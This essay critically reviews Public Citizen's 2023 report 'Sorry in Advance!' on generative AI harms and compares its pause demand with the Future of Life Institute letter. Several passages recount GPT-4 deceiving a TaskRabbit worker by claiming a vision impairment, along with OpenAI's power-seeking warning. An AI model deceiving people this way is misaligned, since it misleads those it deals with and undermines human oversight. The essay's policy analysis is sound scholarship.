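# Public Citizen's "Sorry in Advance!" report and its call for a pause on generative AI

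## What Public Citizen published in April 2023, and why then

On 18 April 2023 Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, published *Sorry in Advance!*, a 29-page report by Rick Claypool and Cheyenne Hunt (2023) on the harms of generative artificial intelligence (AI), the kind of software behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The report compiles news stories, studies and company documents on what such tools had already done, or might soon do, to democracy, consumers, equality, workers and the environment. Claypool and Hunt called for a pause until the government had enforceable safeguards in place.

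### A product-safety group looks at chatbots

Ralph Nader, a liberal activist and later a Green Party candidate for president, founded Public Citizen in 1971. Annenberg Classroom's entry *Public Citizen* lists Auto Safety, a Health Research Group and a Litigation Group among the organisation's divisions. Public Citizen takes no government or corporate grants, and its funding comes from supporters, foundations and publication sales. It had more than 500,000 members and supporters when the report came out, and its *About Us* page now lists 1 million.

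In the spring of 2023, Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, looked back on the group's victories, including air bags in cars, the removal of dangerous drugs from the market and the creation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that protects people from abusive lenders. Weissman said the group had started by "demanding what was right, not what people told us was realistic". Its call to pause generative AI, despite the technology's popularity, fits that approach.

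Weissman's column ran in the group's newsletter for May and June 2023. The front page of the same issue carried Hunt's *Public Citizen Report Sounds Alarm on Imminent Harms of Generative AI* (2023) and an article on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for hazardous goods. One of the cases in that article concerned window blinds, whose cords can strangle small children. In 2018 the industry adopted a voluntary standard with strong protections for ready-made blinds but not for custom-made ones. The commission closed the gap with a binding rule in 2022. A manufacturers' association sued, and Public Citizen filed a brief supporting the commission.

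Claypool and Hunt grant that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rivals appear to be making "good faith efforts" to find and limit some harms, but they conclude that self-regulation is not sufficient. They list the remedies a consumer lawyer would want for a car or a crib: testing before release, safety standards, liability for harm, and a government power to block a product that proves unsafe.

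The commission wrote its cord rule for blinds that were already on sale. Claypool and Hunt go further by asking that government be able to slow a new technology "until it is proven safe". That puts the burden of proof on the maker before release, as American law does for new medicines. But a medicine can be tested for its stated use, whereas a chatbot answers whatever its users type, and Claypool and Hunt name no test that would count as proof.

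### The technology in brief

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a prompt, usually a request in everyday language. A large language model is a generative AI system for text. To train one, developers have a computer repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in a passage, compare the prediction with the real text, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve the next prediction. After enough rounds, those numbers reflect which words tend to follow which others across a huge range of subjects. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on 300 billion words, most of them from Common Crawl, a collection of scraped web pages.

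After a model is trained, a company deploys it by putting it into a search engine, phone app or other product. Claypool and Hunt write that training takes weeks or months and millions of dollars, and they cite an estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion in infrastructure to offer its Bing chatbot to all users. Most of the harms they describe come from deployment, but some arise in training, such as the use of artists' work without consent and the low pay of workers who label disturbing text.

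This way of building a model also explains its best-known defect, which the industry calls "hallucination". Training favours a plausible next word, so the model can produce plausible sentences that are false. ChatGPT, for example, cited a *Guardian* article that never existed.

"Sorry in Advance!" calls the broader term "artificial intelligence" ill-defined. The web edition borrows a definition from IBM that is mostly about prediction and classification. The PDF uses one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, that centres on predictions, recommendations and decisions. Neither fits a system that writes essays especially well, but the report's own plain description of generative AI is adequate.

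### The race of early 2023

Claypool and Hunt begin their account at the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos, where ChatGPT was the main topic of conversation, judging by the headlines they quote. OpenAI, then a comparatively small company backed by Microsoft, had released the chatbot in late November 2022. At first it had seemed "little more than a toy", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023). By April, ChatGPT and similar tools had more than 100 million users, according to Public Citizen's *Invitation* to a conference it held that month. Microsoft had built a chatbot into Bing, Google had shown its own, Bard, and Amazon had plans too. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March.

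"Sorry in Advance!" quotes forecasts of the boom at some length. An analyst at the bank UBS put the market for generative AI at nearly $1 trillion, and Cathie Wood of the investment firm ARK Invest expected knowledge workers to become four times as productive by 2030. Claypool and Hunt use these forecasts to argue that companies and their investors should not be the only ones deciding on changes that large. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a sales pitch for the size of the changes. A reader who thought the forecasts were hype also had less reason to fear mass unemployment, though the case for protecting people from fraud or false accusations doesn't depend on them.

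"Sorry in Advance!" contrasts the race with an earlier period when the companies seemed warier. In 2016 Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay from Twitter within 24 hours, after trolls got it to produce racist and misogynistic messages. In 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld it because of concerns about misinformation and bias. Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, took down its science chatbot Galactica after three days because its answers sounded authoritative but were false or biased.

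Only GPT-2 is a case of caution, since OpenAI held it back before the public could use it. Microsoft and Facebook released their bots and retreated when the bots misbehaved. Claypool and Hunt write only that such mishaps "may have convinced" the big companies that the tools were not ready. Their argument for acting quickly rests on the speed of release, not on whether the companies were cautious in the past. When companies put a tool in front of millions of people within months, any harm it does will be widespread and harder to contain than it would have been before release.

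Washington had little in place to slow anyone down. The White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", issued in October 2022, was not binding, and NIST's guidelines of early 2023 were voluntary. The European Union had a draft AI Act, but the arrival of generative models had made its regulators rethink it. Claypool and Hunt quote Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint, on the opening this gave campaigners: "We're having an AI moment. It will not last forever."

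Public Citizen joined a push that other groups had begun in March. On 30 March, nineteen days before the report, the Center for AI and Digital Policy filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Fortune (2023) reported that the center wanted the agency to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI" until there were safeguards against deception and bias, a demand close to Public Citizen's. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, acted at the same time. The Future of Life Institute had also called for a pause in an open letter that month.

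### The title and the aim

The title quotes an apology Snapchat made to its users when it announced My AI, a chatbot running on OpenAI's technology. The company warned that the bot "is prone to hallucination and can be tricked into saying just about anything", asked people to be aware of its "many deficiencies", and added "sorry in advance!" It also told them not to share secrets with My AI or rely on its advice. As Hunt points out, the tool was at first for subscribers only. The announcement was a nearly ideal example for a consumer group, because Snapchat was selling a product while warning in writing that it was unreliable.

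Claypool and Hunt wrote that they wanted "to reframe the conversation around generative A.I." so that the public and policymakers would have a say in it. They saw the existing conversation as one between boosters who expected AI to make everyone rich and detractors who thought it might kill everyone. They wanted to draw attention to damage that was already happening or was easy to foresee, and they set aside the "more speculative threats."

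They did not quite keep to this, because their introduction includes two examples from the debate that the report was supposed to move away from. The first is OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 might take "power-seeking actions". The second is a story from the company's own research, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

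The PDF edition has a similar inconsistency just above the opening of the introduction, where a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears next to the Snapchat notice. Altman said regulation will be critical because "potentially scary" tools might not be far off, although current ones "aren't very scary". His remark supports the case for regulation in general, but it fits poorly in a report about the harm current tools do.

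### How the two authors put it together

Claypool was a research director in the office of Public Citizen's president, known for documenting the decline in enforcement against corporate crime. Public Citizen's *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous* presents a later report by Claypool on chatbots that pass for people. Hunt was the Big Tech accountability advocate in the group's Congress Watch division. Claypool and Hunt thank two outside readers: Sarah Myers West, managing director of the research institute AI Now, and Adam Connor, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The acknowledgments also list five Public Citizen colleagues who gave comments or editorial help, but nobody from the AI industry.

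Claypool and Hunt's report has no original data. It relies on many links to journalism, academic papers, company documents and a few tweets, and these show how quickly the material came together. Articles from *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* about ChatGPT's fabrications date from 5 and 6 April, less than two weeks before publication. Some sources are second-hand, with links to a story on the website Futurism for a McKinsey study on automation and to a finance blog for the UBS forecast. The report also shows signs of haste. Its chapter numbers jump from 2 to 4, and an item about a chatbot from the browser company Brave appears twice.

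The compilation still has some value, because a reader can trace most of its claims to a source, which many advocacy papers don't allow. But each claim is only as reliable as its source, and the two authors rarely assess their sources. They describe the harms they cover as ones that "have been reported and anticipated", and put both kinds in the same bulleted lists.

Public Citizen's publicity mostly dropped the "anticipated" part. Its media alert *A.I. Is Already Harming Democracy, Competition, Consumers, Workers, Climate, and More* has eleven headings, all beginning "A.I. is already". The section on AI "already influencing policymakers" states that AI "can be used" to fake messages from constituents and describes a 2017 episode in which spambots flooded the Federal Communications Commission with comments. That was five years before ChatGPT, and in the report itself Claypool and Hunt attribute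 the episode to "more primitive text-generation methods".

The alert also changed the explanation of the risks. The report attributes many of them less to the technology than to "profit-seeking corporations", while the alert calls them "as much a part of generative A.I. as they are of corporate greed". Rules on data and marketing might fix much of the trouble if it comes from what companies do for profit, but if the technology is equally responsible, a well-behaved company would still ship a tool that invents accusations against real people. The report's own examples support both explanations, and the alert's wording is probably the better summary of them.

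### Who took notice

Most of the coverage came from sympathetic outlets. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, ran a story by Kenny Stancil on the day of publication, which AlterNet republished as *Experts demand 'pause' to artificial intelligence until regulations are imposed* (Stancil, 2023). Stancil quoted the report at length and discussed it alongside the Future of Life Institute's letter, but quoted nobody who disputed the report.

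The sharpest comment came from Public Citizen's own founder. In *The Frankenstein Chatbots Are Erupting* (2023), a column of 16 June that also ran in Common Dreams as *Beware the Coming Flood of Frankenstein Chatbots*, Nader called Claypool "level-headed" and the report free of hyperbole. But on how to achieve the pause, Nader wrote, "Just how, he doesn't say." With so many chatbot makers around the world, Nader thought a halt might be beyond "the limits of effective legal action", as Roscoe Pound, dean of Harvard Law School, had said of the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Nader did not answer this serious objection either, and recommended town meetings and congressional hearings with a deadline for legislation. The column also quoted Altman on the "potentially scary" tools to come but left out the half of the sentence about current ones.

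Academic citations of the report from outside the group are hard to find. The report entered the official record in December 2025, when J.B. Branch, then Big Tech accountability advocate, submitted testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) wrote that Public Citizen had "consistently warned of the very harms we witness today" and cited "Sorry in Advance!" in the first footnote, along with four other Public Citizen publications.

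## The harms the report listed, and how they have held up

Claypool and Hunt put reported and expected harms in the same lists, so readers have to sort them. By April 2023, most of the harms to particular people had already happened, while most of those to elections, jobs and the climate were forecasts. The figures also need checking, because several differ from those in the original sources.

### Democracy

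Claypool and Hunt argue that a propagandist who once had to pay writers can now use a language model to fill websites and inboxes for almost nothing. They cite a study in which ChatGPT wrote messages about as persuasive as those of human writers. If language models are no more persuasive than people, the danger comes from how many messages they can produce.

Large volumes of automated text do harm partly through how people respond to them. After spambots flooded the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, the agency ignored comments from non-experts and considered only legal arguments, which also excluded members of the public who had written in good faith. The law professors Nikolas Guggenberger and Peter Salib expect something similar in public debate. Once bots pass for people, they argue, people will suspect one another of being bots, especially those they disagree with. This is the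 most interesting idea in the chapter because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing a fake.

The chapter cites a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, prompted Google's chatbot Bard on themes such as climate, COVID-19 and antisemitism. Bard produced text promoting false and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 cases. The testers were trying to get such text, so the result is evidence of what a propagandist could do with Bard, not of how often ordinary users encountered falsehoods. Claypool and Hunt list it alongside things people had actually done, such as a right-wing publication's deepfake, seen by millions, of President Biden announcing a draft for the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT had also harmed people without anyone intending it, by falsely stating that a law professor had been accused of sexual harassment and that an Australian politician had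 been convicted of bribery.

Claypool and Hunt predicted that fakes would mislead voters in future elections. A clear attempt came nine months later, in January 2024. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote. It is unclear whether fakes have damaged democracy, and it may remain so, because researchers can count fakes much more easily than the votes they changed.

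### Consumers

Most of the harms in the consumer chapter arise because chatbots talk like people. Customers may tell them things they would not type into a form, lonely users may grow attached to them, and criminals can use their fluency. Chatbots also get basic facts wrong. As an example, Claypool and Hunt write that an error by Bard at its first demonstration cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, $100 million in share value.

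Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, reported that Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, a loss of $100 billion. The report's figure of $100 million would have been less than a hundredth of 1% of the company's value, too small to notice. The wrong figure weakens the example, which was already an odd choice for a consumer group because the people who lost money were shareholders.

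The chapter's main figure on fraud has a more serious problem, because it appears to cover phone impostors of every kind, including those who did not use AI. Claypool and Hunt write that in 2022 scammers used AI to imitate the voices of loved ones and took more than $11 million from thousands of people. They link to a story in *The Washington Post*, whose figures came from officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to a summary by the technology site Android Authority. Americans had filed more than 36,000 reports of impostor scams, and over 5,000 of these victims had lost money by phone, $11 million in all. Those counts don't separate callers who cloned a voice from callers who simply pretended to be a relative, so the share of the money taken using AI is unknown.

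Official figures on AI fraud took three more years to arrive. The FBI first included them in its report on internet crime in 2025, which counted 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all cyber-enabled crime. The bureau said the AI figures might be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes. Older people lost $352 million of the AI total, according to AARP, the lobby group for older Americans.

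The forecast of "intensified, widespread consumer and financial fraud" came true, though most of the losses did not come from calls by fake relatives. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, iTnews reports. The security company TrendLife estimated that cloned voices in fake family emergencies cost Americans a little over $5 million in 2025, according to the television station WFTV. A security company has little reason to underestimate the threat, but the estimate could still be low because some victims never learn that the voice was fake.

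AI also explains only part of the general rise in fraud. Americans reported losing $8.8 billion to scams in 2022, according to AARP's *Americans Lost Record-Breaking $8.8 Billion to Scams in 2022*, and $15.9 billion in 2025, according to the FTC. The FBI's $893 million is equal to about an eighth of that increase. The comparison is rough because the two agencies count differently, but even if the FBI's figure is much too low, most of the rise would still have other causes.

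The most serious case in the report is the suicide of a Belgian man who had spent six weeks talking to a chatbot on a platform called Chai. The chatbot told him it loved him and falsely claimed that his wife and children were dead. Claypool and Hunt link to an article based on his widow's account. One death can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, because people who are already ill may be the most likely to spend weeks talking to one. Still, a product that sends such messages to an isolated user is defective, whatever else was happening in the user's life.

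Allegations similar to those in the Belgian case have since reached American courts. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death. These complaints give only the families' side and don't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

Claypool and Hunt also describe a case that complicates the argument for withdrawing chatbots. Replika, an app that sells AI companions, turned off its erotic features after the Italian authorities intervened. Users grieved so badly that a Reddit forum posted links to a suicide hotline. Their attachment was a harm of the product, but losing the features caused the immediate distress. Halting a chatbot that people already depend on can cause the same distress, which halting it before release would avoid.

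### Inequality

The chapter on inequality is the most mixed of the five. A model trained on pictures or text that reflect prejudice will tend to reproduce it. Claypool and Hunt cite a study in which image generators, asked for pictures of authority figures, tended to produce people who looked white and male. But they also include ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem praising Donald Trump after it had written one for Biden, a complaint about political bias that has little to do with inequality.

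Claypool and Hunt give little evidence for their warning about policing. They write that new programs "seek to expedite" the drawing of police sketches, and that the realistic results could lead to wrongful arrests. The reasoning is sound, since a realistic picture based on a vague memory could mislead investigators. But one of their links leads to an entry in a hackathon, a short contest in which programmers build prototypes. A contest entry is not evidence that any police force was about to use such a tool, and it is still unclear whether the forecast will prove right.

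Sexual deepfakes were already hurting people. Image generators let users with no special skill put a real person's face on a pornographic body, and one schoolteacher lost her job after parents learned of sexual content someone had made of her. Experts on abuse expected harassment and extortion to increase. Congress responded with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The harm is well established, but the law's passage doesn't show how many people have been harmed or how fast the abuse has grown.

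The economic part of the chapter makes longer-term predictions. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2017 that automation would leave many workers worse off while the companies behind it took an outsized share of the gains. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar prediction in 2021, writing that unless policy changed, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". Claypool and Hunt add that 70% of people with new AI doctorates went to work for companies, up from a fifth two decades earlier. That supports their point about who directs the research, but it is weak evidence of how the gains will be divided, and three years is too short to test a prediction about the whole economy.

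### Workers

The best-documented harm to workers happened before ChatGPT reached the public. OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label examples of abusive text so that it could build a filter. The labellers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to a *Time* investigation that Claypool and Hunt cite. Three teams in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Each worker labelled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, and some passages ran to 1,000 words. Workers told *Time* that the job had left them mentally scarred, and Sama ended the contract early. This harm had already happened when the report came out, and it arose from training, so restrictions on selling the finished chatbot would not by themselves have prevented it.

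Claypool and Hunt rely on OpenAI research for their claims about job losses. In the chapter on inequality, they correctly quote its finding that about 80% of the US workforce "could have at least 10% of their work tasks affected", and that around 19% of workers might see at least half of their tasks affected. But a few paragraphs later, at the start of the chapter on workers, they restate this as "80% of U.S. jobs will be affected".

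The short version drops the 10% threshold and turns "could" into "will". For most workers in the 80%, the finding may mean that software could change a small part of the job, which might make the job easier, duller or no different. The 19% figure is the one relevant to replacement, though AI can affect a task without taking it over. The PDF edition links the claim to a *Vice* article instead of the paper, and the article's web address includes the words "will have jobs impacted". Claypool and Hunt probably took the claim from there, although they also had the paper's own sentence. They quote OpenAI's caution that affected tasks can't necessarily be fully automated, but reply that "the likely consequences are clear".

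AI's effect on jobs is still unclear in late 2026. An estimate of how many tasks AI could affect doesn't show whether employers will cut staff or keep the same people and expect more from them. The mass unemployment that the report's opening pages suggest has not happened. A smaller harm is plausible but not established: employers may be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do.

### The environment

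More computing takes more electricity, much of which still comes from burning fuel. Claypool and Hunt write that people have compared the energy needed to train a large language model to the construction and lifetime use of five cars. They link to a copy of an article from The Conversation that compared carbon emissions rather than energy.

The five-car comparison comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper estimated that an architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries many designs for a model to find a good one, emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide. An average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel. Journalists applied the comparison to training a model rather than designing one, but training one of the models in the study once emitted 192 pounds, or about one 650th of the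 car's lifetime emissions.

The estimate for the search was also far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues explain in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the original researchers had tested designs on small stand-in tasks, while Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size ones. The estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, which had run the search in efficient data centres. Most of the team behind the correction worked at Google and had an interest in a low number, but they also had records outsiders lacked.

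Claypool and Hunt chose the wrong evidence for their comparison, but they did not exaggerate. Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken estimate for the search and nearly ten cars' worth. Five cars was therefore too low for the kind of model the report discussed.

*Sorry in Advance!* garbles a second comparison in the same sentence, describing a car driving between New York and San Francisco and back 550 times. The original *WIRED* article, as quoted in a reader's notes on Anagora, *The Generative AI Race Has a Dirty Secret*, described one person making 550 round trips. That person was evidently flying, since the figure works out at roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per trip, close to the 1.2 tonnes that Patterson and colleagues give for one passenger's return flight.

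Both comparisons concern training, which is probably the smaller part of the problem. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that 80 to 90% of machine-learning work is running finished models. The software developer Simon Willison cites a 2025 estimate that one response from a large openly available model uses 6,706 joules, about as much as a microwave oven uses in eight seconds. At that rate, about 690 million responses, or roughly seven for each of 100 million users, would use as much electricity as training GPT-3.

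The report's main environmental forecast concerns the use of generative AI. Claypool and Hunt write that adding it to search would require search engines to increase their computing power four to five times. Stokel-Walker (2023) likewise wrote in *Generative AI's Dirty Secret* that it "could require a fivefold increase". The forecast is broader in the report's summary, which says that some of the biggest technology companies would have to increase their total computing power by that much "and, thus, their carbon footprints". Search is only one part of Google's business and a smaller part of Microsoft's.

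The "thus" is also wrong, because emissions depend on the chips, the data centre and the source of its electricity as well as the amount of computing. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* which found that the computing capacity of the world's data centres had increased by 550% from 2010, while their energy use rose by only 6%. A Google spokesperson told Scientific American for *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?* that the machine cost of an AI search answer had fallen by 80% since the company first tested the feature. If energy use fell in proportion to cost, each answer would need a fifth of the electricity it did at first.

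Claypool and Hunt were right, though, that efficiency has not kept up with growth. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Leffer that the expansion of data centres had begun to outpace efficiency gains by the end of 2020. Google and Microsoft each reported that their energy use more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot account for all of it. The forecast of a fourfold to fivefold increase for search remains unsettled and is hard for outsiders to test. Willison notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused to share useful numbers when reporters asked in 2025 how much energy their models used.

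## The pause it asked for, compared with the Future of Life Institute's letter

Even an accurate list of harms doesn't show that anyone should stop selling a product. Governments usually regulate cars and loans while people keep using them. Claypool and Hunt therefore need further arguments to justify a pause, and they divide these between the introduction and conclusion of "Sorry in Advance!".

### From harms to a halt

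Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Generative AI is already harming people, and more harm is foreseeable.
2. Companies are releasing it so fast that the harm will spread widely and become harder to contain.
3. Companies will not restrain themselves enough, because much of the harm comes from the pursuit of profit.
4. The rules that governments have written are voluntary or unfinished.
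5. So there should be a pause until binding safeguards exist.

The case for a pause depends mostly on the claim about speed. Harm, greed and weak rules are reasons to write better rules, but only the danger of waiting is a reason to pause while legislators write them. Claypool and Hunt assert that danger more than they demonstrate it, and one of their own examples is evidence against it. Microsoft restrained its Bing chatbot after release, when it had begun to accuse a reporter of "fake news". A company can change an online product for every user at once, which no carmaker can do. The danger of waiting is greater where the harm is permanent or where the maker no longer controls copies of the tool.

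The claim about profit also supports a pause less than Claypool and Hunt want. As an example, they write that nothing about generative AI requires abusive data practices, and they blame corporations' wish to use the data for marketing. If so, Congress could ban those practices without taking chatbots off the market.

The report's review of the rules is stronger. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out five principles: people should be protected from unsafe systems, discrimination by algorithms and abusive data practices, told when a system is making a decision, and able to deal with a human being instead. It gave nobody the power to enforce them, yet some businesses complained that it could "stifle innovation". Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce praised NIST's guidelines, which were also voluntary.

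The European Union's draft AI Act was meant to bind companies. It would have banned a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens, regulated "high-risk" ones, such as medical systems, and left most others largely alone. Claypool and Hunt object that many troubling uses of generative AI would fall outside the high-risk group. A law that sorts systems by use is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no single use. U.S. Representative Ted Lieu wanted a new federal agency for AI, but the resolution he wrote with ChatGPT's help only urged Congress to pay attention to AI.

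### What would stop?

The word "pause" appears in two sentences of "Sorry in Advance!", and neither specifies what would be paused. In the summary, Claypool and Hunt ask for a pause until "meaningful government safeguards are in place to protect the public". They end the conclusion with "Until then, we need a pause."

The context suggests a pause on deployment, since Public Citizen wanted rules "before corporations disseminate A.I. technology widely". But millions of people were already using ChatGPT and similar tools, so a pause could mean no new models, no new products built on existing models, or the withdrawal of products already on sale. The mildest version would let Snapchat keep My AI, while the harshest would take ChatGPT offline. Public Citizen's media alert asked for a pause on "the new generative A.I. technologies", which doesn't specify which of these it meant. Common Dreams,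 a friendly outlet, later described the demand as a pause in development, which would include training.

Claypool and Hunt also don't name an agency, court or statute that would impose the pause, which is the gap Nader noticed. They list things regulation "can" do, such as requiring tests or imposing liability, but don't make any of them a condition for lifting the pause. They don't explain how a company would comply, which a campaign report should do even if it doesn't include a draft bill.

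### The letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 31,000 people have signed it, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI also lists as a prominent signatory Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which filed a complaint about GPT with the Federal Trade Commission in March 2023.

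The central request in the Future of Life Institute's letter is that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, to ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, and liability for harm.

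The letter's request is much more specific than Public Citizen's demand, but it also has gaps. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. The letter also sets a minimum length for the pause but no maximum, and does not say what should happen if six months pass without agreed protocols.

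| | The report | The FLI letter |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Apparently the spread of generative AI products; possibly training as well | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | Until "meaningful government safeguards" exist | At least six months |
| Who acts | Government, with no particular agency or law | AI labs first, governments if the labs fail to act quickly |
| Which risks justify it | Fraud, misinformation, bias, lost work, pollution and other present or foreseeable harms | Propaganda and lost jobs, but also machines that replace people and loss of control over civilisation |
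| What happens meanwhile | Legislators and regulators write binding rules | Labs and outside experts write safety protocols, and developers help policymakers build regulation |

The two pauses barely overlap. The Future of Life Institute said its pause would not affect "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market", so almost every product in Public Citizen's report could have stayed on sale, and Microsoft could have put GPT-4 into more of its software. OpenAI could have trained a much stronger model under a halt on deployment alone, as long as nobody released it.

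The two pauses address different dangers. A ban on selling products suits the danger that ordinary chatbots will defraud and mislead people. It may come too late for a model that its own makers can't control, because they will already have built it and begun running it. Someone worried about both dangers would need both pauses.

Claypool and Hunt never mention the letter, though it had been in the news for weeks and they put a remark by Musk in favour of regulation at the front of their PDF. They may have wanted to avoid a debate about human extinction, but they do discuss related risks. They cite GPT-4's deception of a TaskRabbit worker, OpenAI's warning about power-seeking, and what OpenAI calls "acceleration" risk, which they take to mean AI advancing faster than people can control or understand it. They add that this last risk is "not purely hypothetical".

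The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also used the TaskRabbit story, but more carefully. It wrote that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" the worker, which allows for the role of the people who gave the model its task. Claypool and Hunt describe GPT-4 as "hiring" the worker and call the story "indicative of the power of the technology". They also suggest that regulation could prevent "nightmare scenarios" by slowing deployment until a technology is "proven safe". Slowing deployment would not help with a scenario that begins during training or in a company's own tests, so FLI's remedy better fits the risks that Claypool and Hunt set aside.

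### Between the letter and its critics

Some of the letter's harshest critics were people whose work it cited. Its first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Claypool and Hunt cite the same paper for its warning about machines that mimic people. On 31 March its authors replied to FLI through DAIR, a research institute, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote in its summary that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

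That is close to Public Citizen's diagnosis, but it isn't a judgment on pausing. The four agreed with some of FLI's proposals, including watermarks, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They address pausing more directly in the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, where they reject the idea that AI is on "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". A pause changes the speed, whereas they wanted to change who decides what gets built and for whose benefit. Their position doesn't rule out a halt, but it offers little support for one that ends with the same companies resuming the same work.

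Bender repeated this argument in August 2023 in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Their examples, which include wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography, are similar to those Claypool and Hunt list.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected a pause outright. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they called broad moratoriums naive and "ultimately counterproductive". They thought FLI had borrowed its remedy from nuclear weapons and human cloning, which can be contained because the technology is expensive and few people know how to build it, whereas language models were far cheaper and getting cheaper. They proposed regulating each application through "product safety and consumer protection",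 with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical tools.

Public Citizen itself works on product safety, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Claypool and Hunt want much the same rules as Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two pairs disagree about whether companies may keep releasing products while officials write those rules.

They also differ about some of the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that language models would cause a flood of propaganda, because distributing disinformation had always been harder than writing it. They worried more about people trusting careless output, such as the 77 financial articles that the technology site CNET drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which contained errors. Claypool and Hunt also list CNET, but they put mass-produced propaganda first, as FLI did.

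Narayanan and Kapoor also criticized FLI for "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its product. The term fits parts of "Sorry in Advance!" just as well, especially the passages on power-seeking and the 80% of jobs. Public Citizen agrees with the critics on which harms matter most and with FLI on the remedy, though its description of the harms sometimes resembles FLI's.

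The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers also deserved attention, and that these and the control of stronger systems were "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is logically right, but it doesn't answer the complaint that public attention is limited and that FLI had directed a lot of it to the future.

### Would a pause have worked?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most practical objection, made in AI Snake Oil, is that "pausing new AI development does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models." This counts against FLI's pause, and against Public Citizen's unless it includes withdrawing products. Even withdrawal would not reach every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a version of Meta's LLaMA model, about as capable as GPT-3, that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. Claypool and Hunt describe a similar case, in which Stanford researchers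 used OpenAI's model to help train a new one, built on Meta's, with much less labour and expense than usual. Claypool and Hunt present this as a reason for alarm, but it is also a reason to doubt that a pause could be maintained.

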